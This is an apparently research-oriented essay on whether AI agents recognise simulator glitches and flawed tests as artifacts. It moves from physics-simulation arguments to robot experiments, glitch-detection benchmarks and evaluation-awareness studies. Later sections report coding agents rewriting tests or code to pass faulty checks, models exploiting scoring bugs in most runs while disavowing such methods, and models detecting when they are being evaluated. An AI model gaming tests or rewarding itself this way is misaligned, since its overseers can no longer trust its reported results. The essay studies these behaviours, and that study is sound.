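Terence Horgan rejects Chalmers's view that a simulated world is real. According to Chalmers, Horgan has to say that our theories about space would be false if nothing around us had the spatial properties we experience, even if the theories made correct predictions. Horgan's position doesn't separate bugs from laws, because if no simulated ball really moves through space, "the wall stopped the ball" and "the ball went through the wall" are both false.

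The size of the simulation matters more. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, discusses Eric Schwitzgebel's example of a simulation of a single city, whose inhabitants would have false beliefs about everywhere else. A game level is far smaller, and a language model placed in one could be wrong about nearly everything outside it. Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to an agent that has no experiences, because he says that a simulation connected to nobody's experience is simply a simulation.

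### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

*Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) calculates what one kind of simulator artifact would look like from inside the simulation. Its model is lattice QCD, a method for calculating the strong nuclear force that replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. Lattice QCD could then simulate regions only a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre). Beane and colleagues assumed that whoever simulated our universe started in the same way, with a cubic grid and the equations that need the least computation.

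On such a grid, a particle's energy depends on its direction. For a simple massless particle, the relation is

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

Here b is the distance between grid points, E is the energy, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the parts of the momentum along the grid's three axes, in units that make the speed of light 1. A particle with total momentum 1/b has an energy of 0.925/b if it moves along an axis and 0.950/b, or 2.7% more, if it moves diagonally through the grid's cubes. At a hundredth of that momentum, the difference is about 3 parts in a million. So the best place to look for it is in cosmic rays, the most energetic particles known.

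Ordinary physics already predicts a limit on the energy of cosmic rays. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should lose energy by colliding with radiation left over from the early universe. A grid with spacing b would impose its own limit, at an energy of roughly 1/b. Since cosmic rays reach energies near the collision limit, Beane and colleagues conclude that b can be no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometres. Their estimate of the collision limit is higher than the figure above, but it is rough. If the grid caused the observed limit, the most energetic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid were much finer, collisions would limit the rays' energy first and hide the grid's effect.

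If astronomers found the cubic pattern, it would be good evidence of a grid, though Beane and colleagues note that other physics can also give space a preferred direction. It would not show that anyone had built the grid, because a universe naturally made of small cubes could produce the same pattern. To infer a simulator from the grid, the researchers rely on their professional knowledge that programs store space as points, that finer grids take more computation, and that early programs tend to skip corrections. They admit that corrections are now so easy to add that probably only the very earliest universe simulations would lack them.

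Beane and colleagues argue that a simulator with finite resources must use a grid of some size, which leaves open "the possibility for the simulated to discover the simulators". Physicists without computers could discover the same grid, but they would probably take it for a law about space.

People who know about grids can also mistake other effects for signs of one. Physicists considered grid equations of this kind as an explanation for OPERA's apparent measurement of faster-than-light neutrinos, which turned out to be caused by a loose cable. In 2012, the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, also differed slightly from theory. A grid could have explained the difference, but only if it were nearly 3,000 times coarser than cosmic-ray observations allow.

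Beane and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the cosmological constant may be a rounding error, though they say nobody can test this at present. The constant is a number in Einstein's equation for gravity, and it is very small but not zero. Somebody may have entered zero into the program with too little precision. A physicist who had measured the constant just as well but had never heard of rounding errors would write it into the equation as a constant of nature.

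## Which existing systems represent artifacts as artifacts, and how to test it

Stories about agents exploiting simulators rarely show whether the agent represented the exploit as an artifact. To test this, an experimenter needs a situation in which an agent that does would act differently from one that has only learned where it can pass through walls. At least five tests could do this, but the experimenter would have to rule out a more ordinary explanation for each result.

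### Five tests

One test is to signal a change in the engine. Suppose a robot has trained on both the leaky and the repaired versions of the wall task, with a green lamp in the leaky version and a red lamp in the repaired one. While the robot is on its way to the wall, the experimenter repairs the engine and turns the lamp red. A robot with a variable for the engine goes around the wall without pushing on it, while a robot without one has to push and fail before it learns to go around.

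That can be slow. The Q-learning robot's estimate for driving forward at the weak spot had reached about −61, compared with −400 for going round. After the repair, each failed push takes one step and leaves the robot where it was, so the bracket in the update rule is −1 and the estimate falls by 0.1. If the robot always takes the action with the best estimate, it will push about 3,390 times before it turns away.

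A robot that drops the trick at once may only have learned to go round when the lamp is red. To rule this out, the experimenter can first let it discover, without any lamp, that the wall trick and the ramp trick either both work or both fail. She then introduces the lamp in levels that contain only ramps, and tests the robot at a wall. She should also include an intended door that works in both versions, because a robot that becomes cautious about everything under a red lamp would avoid the door too.

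An experimenter could also check whether finding one glitch leads the agent to expect others with the same cause. The glitches should look different, so that the agent can't generalise from their appearance. The earlier examples of the spring and the ball would work well because both glitches depend on the engine's time step. With a step of 1/60 of a second, explicit Euler multiplies the spring's energy by about 5.2 every second, and a ball at 30 m/s passes through a 20 cm wall 60% of the time. With a step of 1/120, the figures are 2.3 and 20%. An agent with experience of both time steps could watch the spring for a second and predict how likely the ball is to pass through the wall. It might do this only because it has seen the two effects occur together. If so, it would also expect the ball to pass through when a visible motor is driving the spring, whereas an agent that attributes both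 effects to the engine would discount the energy the motor adds.

Another test is whether the agent will give up reward to learn which engine is running. In the earlier example with two equally likely versions of the engine, the best plan without knowing the version takes 256 steps on average. A robot that knew the version would need 82 steps in the leaky one and 400 in the repaired one, an average of 241. A robot that doesn't know should therefore go up to about 15 steps out of its way to read a sign with the version number. Some agents seek out anything new, so the experimenter needs a second sign, equally far away, that shows something useless, such as yesterday's weather.

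If the agent is a neural network, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the engine version from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the version, but the agent may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies the version, such as the robot's speed. The researchers therefore have to change the activity to the pattern for the other version and see whether the robot stops using the wall trick. Any large change could disrupt the robot's behaviour, so they should compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

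An experimenter can ask a system that uses language whether the wall is faulty, but the system could be repeating phrases from the many complaints people have written about game characters who walk through walls. One control is to describe the same behaviour in two games with different design notes and see whether the answer changes. Another is to check whether the answer predicts what the system then does.

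*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to sign in sentences, but when he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Asking a language model "Is this a bug?" may prompt it in the same way. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the ape researchers for never stating a null hypothesis, such as that the animals signed more or less at random until food arrived.

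The tests that don't use language can show that an agent has a variable for its engine, but not that it regards one version as faulty. To test for that, an experimenter would have to check whether the agent can predict which tricks a designer will remove.

### Robots trained on varied physics

Designers often vary the physics during training so that a robot will cope with the real world, a method called domain randomization. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass and friction. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives the value estimate that results:

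μ(s, a) ≈ E[Q(s, a; φ)]

Here φ stands for the physical settings and E for the average over all of them. Suppose 1 variant in 20 has a hole in the wall. Driving at the wall takes 60 steps in that variant and 420 in the others, where the robot wastes 20 steps before going round. The average is 402 steps, slightly more than the 400 needed to go round at once. A robot that learns this average will stop trying the wall, even if it doesn't represent holes as coming from the engine.

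A robot with a memory can do better by working out which variant it is in. The best-studied example is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), whose policy was a network with a running memory, trained in simulation under widely varied physics. To test whether the policy learned about its surroundings as it worked, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The network's weights stayed fixed, so it could adapt only through its memory. The first flip took longest, and later flips settled at around 4 seconds, about 1.6 seconds faster than the first.

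After the 10th and 30th flips, the researchers either erased the hand's memory without changing the physics or drew new physical settings without changing the memory. In both cases, the hand flipped more slowly at first and then sped up again, but it was more likely to fail when the physics had changed. The researchers suggest that it was still making movements suited to the old physics.

This is close to the first test, except that the hand received no signal that the physics had changed. It therefore kept its old behavior at first and needed a few flips to adjust.

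The researchers also trained probes on the memory to predict whether a setting was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand handled the Rubik's cube, accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but only 50–60% for its mass. The hand flipped the cube slowly, so the mass probably mattered less. A finer probe, which chose between eight possible sizes, started with 3 bits of uncertainty and ended with about 2, equivalent to choosing between four equally likely sizes, so the memory held only a rough estimate of size.

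In a related task with a plain block, the researchers compared four policies trained under increasingly varied conditions. Probe accuracy for the block's size rose from 68% for the policy trained with the least variety to 83% for the one trained with the most. The policies trained with more variety generally trained for longer too, which may account for part of the difference.

One of the settings the researchers probed was the length of a time step. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.13 seconds, far longer than a typical physics-engine step, so it was probably the interval between the policy's commands, which a real robot's controller also has. Even if the time step were purely a feature of the simulator, the memory could record it in the same way as the size of the cube, without marking either as something a programmer had chosen. Erasing the whole memory shows that the hand uses it, but not what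 it uses each part for. The researchers never altered the estimate of one setting to see whether the hand would act on the new value.

A probe's label can also be too specific. If a 10 N force pushes a sliding object against a drag of c times its speed v, its acceleration is

a = (10 − cv)/m

When pushed with a force of 10 N, an object moving at 1 m/s with a mass of 2 kg and a drag coefficient of 2 accelerates at 4 m/s². So does one with a mass of 1 kg and a coefficient of 6. A robot that has measured only this acceleration can't tell the two apart. A probe for "mass" may still do quite well if heavy objects in the robot's training happened to have low drag. *PIN-WM* (2025), which presents a method for pushing and flipping objects, notes that several sets of physical settings can explain the same observations. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*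 (2026) therefore designs movements that separate the effects of different settings, and tests them on a real humanoid robot. A wall that objects can pass through raises the same difficulty, because the cause may be a long time step or a missing mesh.

Recent methods often build in the estimates that the robot hand developed by itself. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), for example, has the agent explicitly estimate hidden physical settings from its history. This may produce a better robot, but we learn less from it about what agents come to represent without such help.

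The same is true of robots that seek information. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), a robot lifts an object to learn its mass and scrubs a surface to learn its friction. *Poke and Strike* (2025) deals with physical properties that a robot can discover only by moving in ways the task doesn't require. This resembles the test in which an agent gives something up to read a sign. However, the designers built the search for information into the training, and the robots investigated objects, not whether anything in the simulator was a mistake.

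### Moving agents between engines

Moving a trained agent to another engine shows how much its behavior depends on the engine it was trained in. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro ran this test on five tasks, with 100 agents for each combination of task, algorithm and engine. The table gives average scores, out of 200, for agents trained with the PPO algorithm to balance a pole on a cart. The researchers used two physics engines, Bullet and ODE, as well as equations written directly into the OpenAI Gym toolkit.

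| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

Each agent did well in the version it was trained in and worse in the others. Agents trained in ODE kept more than half of their score in Gym and almost none of it in Bullet. Scores also varied widely between individual agents, with a standard deviation of 66 points for those that moved from ODE to Gym.

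Habits that exploit one engine's quirks may not fully explain the losses. On another pole-balancing task, agents trained in MuJoCo with an algorithm called DDPG averaged only 17 in MuJoCo but 105 when the researchers moved them to Bullet, so they hadn't simply fitted themselves to the engine they trained in. The Bullet version may be easier, or more forgiving of clumsy control.

The experiment can't show whether any agent recognised the change, because the agents received no signal and stopped learning after the move. Even an agent that represented its engine would fail in the same way if it couldn't find out how the new one worked. According to *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, robot policies still perform worse on real hardware when the simulated dynamics differ from the real ones.

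Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an agent without language represents a simulator's fault as a fault. The robot hand shows that an agent can track physical settings that vary, but researchers don't appear to have tried the lamp, the spring and ball, or the priced sign with glitches, or to have altered an internal variable for the engine version.

### Glitches in game footage

Vision-language models are language models that also accept images. Several groups have asked them to find glitches in games, mostly to reduce the work of human testers. The models watch footage instead of playing, so these tests can show whether a model recognises an event as unintended, but not whether it uses that knowledge to act.

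*RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,000 video frames from a demonstration game. Half of them contain a glitch, such as a character floating above the floor, sinking into a wall or missing an arm. The researchers programmed the glitches themselves, so they knew which frames were faulty. They showed each frame to five models in three ways: alone, next to a clean frame from a similar moment in the same video, and next to an unrelated picture. The table gives the share of correct answers.

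| Model | Frame alone | With matching clean frame | With unrelated frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 77% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 73% | 54% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 57% | 68% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58% | 63% | 51% |

Four of the models improved when they had the clean frame for comparison. In one example, GPT-5 detected nothing wrong with a robot until it was also given a frame of the same robot with both arms. The unrelated frame didn't help GPT-5, so the improvement came from the comparison, not from having a second picture.

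Gemini did worse with the clean frame. It found 98% of the glitches, up from 61%, but it also flagged about 71% of the clean frames, up from 26%. I calculated the rates for clean frames from the published precision and recall.

The model seems to have treated almost any difference between the two frames as a fault. Opening a door also changes how it looks, so to find faults by comparing frames, the viewer must know which changes the designer allows.

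Judging whether an event is a glitch often requires knowing the game. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding*, give the example of a boat flying through the sky, which is a physics failure in one game and normal in another. They collected 5,238 videos from 120 games and asked models to describe each glitch and say when it happened. The best unaided model scored 26% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed glitches and false alarms. The commercial models they tested, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old by 2026. Six open models averaged 14% unaided and 36% when the team added a system that summarises the game so far, weighs each suspected glitch against an ordinary in-game explanation, and links separate sightings of the same glitch.

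The videos came from a Reddit forum where players post odd moments, and annotators checked the descriptions. The labels therefore reflect what players and annotators considered a glitch, and the developers might disagree. Some models' training data may also include the posts.

Results on public benchmarks don't always carry over to a studio's own games. *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly classified 82.9% of images from the public VideoGameQA-Bench, but only 46% of images from a game in development. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (2026), Lu, Senchenko and colleagues ran a model on 41 hours of test footage, and only half of the frames it flagged contained a bug.

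VideoGameQA-Bench also includes visual regression, in which testers compare an image from a new version of a game with an approved one. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that the best accuracy on this task was 45.2%, although models did better at recognising glitches. This may be because many glitches look wrong to anyone who knows how solid bodies behave, whereas a regression test depends on what the game's designer approved. Pairing identical footage with two different statements of the designer's wishes would separate knowledge of how objects behave from knowledge of what the designer wants, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues did this.

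### Language models and flawed tests

Programming agents work with explicit standards, usually a specification and tests based on it. When the specification and tests conflict, an agent can treat either one as wrong.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such conflicts on purpose. In one task, the agent had to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k equal to 3, there are two (12 and 18), but the researchers changed the test to expect three. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed must have broken it, either by changing the tests or by writing code to suit them. GPT-5 did this in 54% of the tasks that were based on repairs to real software and had two contradictory tests.

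The researchers then gave agents a way to report an error in the task and stop. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original, sound tasks dropped only slightly, so the models weren't just using the new option to avoid work. GPT-5 could evidently tell that something was wrong in many of the cases where it would otherwise have satisfied the faulty test.

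This is good evidence that some language models can judge a program by a standard other than its actual behaviour. But the researchers supplied the standard in the prompt, so the agent only had to notice that two texts disagreed. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On a set of short programming puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to look for flawed tests and stop if it found any. An agent that looks for flaws when told to may not do so unprompted.

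A model can also know what people want and act against it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited faults in scoring code. When METR asked about such methods, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users didn't want them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a table from METR's work in which a model exploited the scoring in 80% of runs on one task, 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended, and 70% when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack". If METR made only a few runs with each prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

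The disavowals have two possible explanations. The model may represent the fault as a fault and exploit it anyway. Or its training may have taught it to disapprove of cheating when someone raises the subject, without connecting that answer to what it does while programming. To tell which is right, researchers would need to alter whatever in the network marks a method as unintended and see whether the answers and the behaviour change together.

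In other cases, an agent takes the program's actual behaviour as its standard. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a test for some river-mapping software. At first the test required a clear error message when inputs were missing, and the source code contained a check meant to produce one. When the agent ran the program, however, the program crashed later with an unrelated arithmetic error. The agent rewrote the test to require the arithmetic error, and all 59 tests passed. In Turner's terms, the agent started with a specification and ended up treating it as a theory. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes that if an agent can run its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't show that it built what someone asked for.

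Agents don't judge their own tests well either. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to software in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. After a failed stage, the agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. When one of their own tests failed, they usually dismissed it. This was somewhat reasonable, because their tests barely predicted the hidden test results. In a matched comparison, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agents' own final test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed.

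An agent that often calls tests flawed may also be right by luck, because some benchmarks contain many flawed tests. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative forum post, cites OpenAI's audit of a widely used programming benchmark. In 18.8% of the tasks OpenAI examined, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the task description. *ImpossibleBench* guards against lucky guesses by including the same tasks with sound tests.

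### Whether models know they are being tested

A model can call somebody else's test flawed without having any idea of its own training. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as knowing that it is an AI system that people train and evaluate. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish knowing how people evaluate language models in general from applying that knowledge to oneself. Only the second would give the agent a picture of the setup that includes itself.

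In 2024, Laine and colleagues published SAD, a set of tests for situational awareness. In one test, the model must answer whether its developers are currently overseeing it. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested how well models distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports Needham and colleagues' results as about 0.83 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

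In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 37 open models, using only chat transcripts. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while models ten times larger scored about 0.07 higher.

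But evaluations often have a recognizable format, such as a multiple-choice question with four options, whereas ordinary users write casually. Devbunova tested whether this difference in format explains the results of probes in Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual requests, and another on prompts whose format and purpose varied separately. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

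| Type of prompt | Usual probe | Probe trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual text from a test | 0% | 100% |
| Casual request from a user | 0% | 0% |
| User's request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. The other probe did much better, which suggests the network also contains information about purpose. But the user requests all came from one collection and the test material from others, so this probe may have learned to tell the collections apart instead.

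When Nayan and colleagues gave their models the same mixture, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to chance. Paraphrasing the SAD questions on oversight significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem with 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a test and the other as a request for help. The test versions may mention a benchmark outright, so a probe could still succeed by detecting such words.

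Nayan and colleagues also altered the activity inside two small models along the direction that their probes associated with evaluation. This changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, while random alterations did not. The method is the same as in the test of altering an internal variable, and the result shows that the models can use information about whether a prompt looks like an evaluation. The variable did not concern whether anything in the setup was a mistake.

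Their experiments on harmful requests are harder to interpret. Telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered their average compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. If the models had been behaving better because they recognised a test, these two messages should have had different effects. Perhaps both made the request seem more serious. Across all the experiments, only 1 of 15 correlations between the different measures of awareness was significant, so a model's score on one measure is a poor predictor of its scores on the others.

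*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems. It rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", partly because the supporting studies didn't separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. The rating would be "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring and "highly implausible" under stricter scoring. The review covers only systems released up to mid-2025, so it doesn't settle whether later models are situationally aware.

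*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests another way a model could appear to know about its training. Different companies build training environments with different ideas of a good answer, so a model may do best by recognising each kind of environment and applying habits that suit it. Like a robot that has learned to drive at dark walls, the model would be responding to a feature of its training setup without needing to know that it was ever in training.

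A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, one with a grader that accepts a particular wrong answer and one with a sound grader. The experimenters would then ask each copy whether its grader had a fault. They would also ask a third model that had seen only samples of the copies' work. If the third model answered just as well, the copies' answers would not be evidence that they had special knowledge of their own training.
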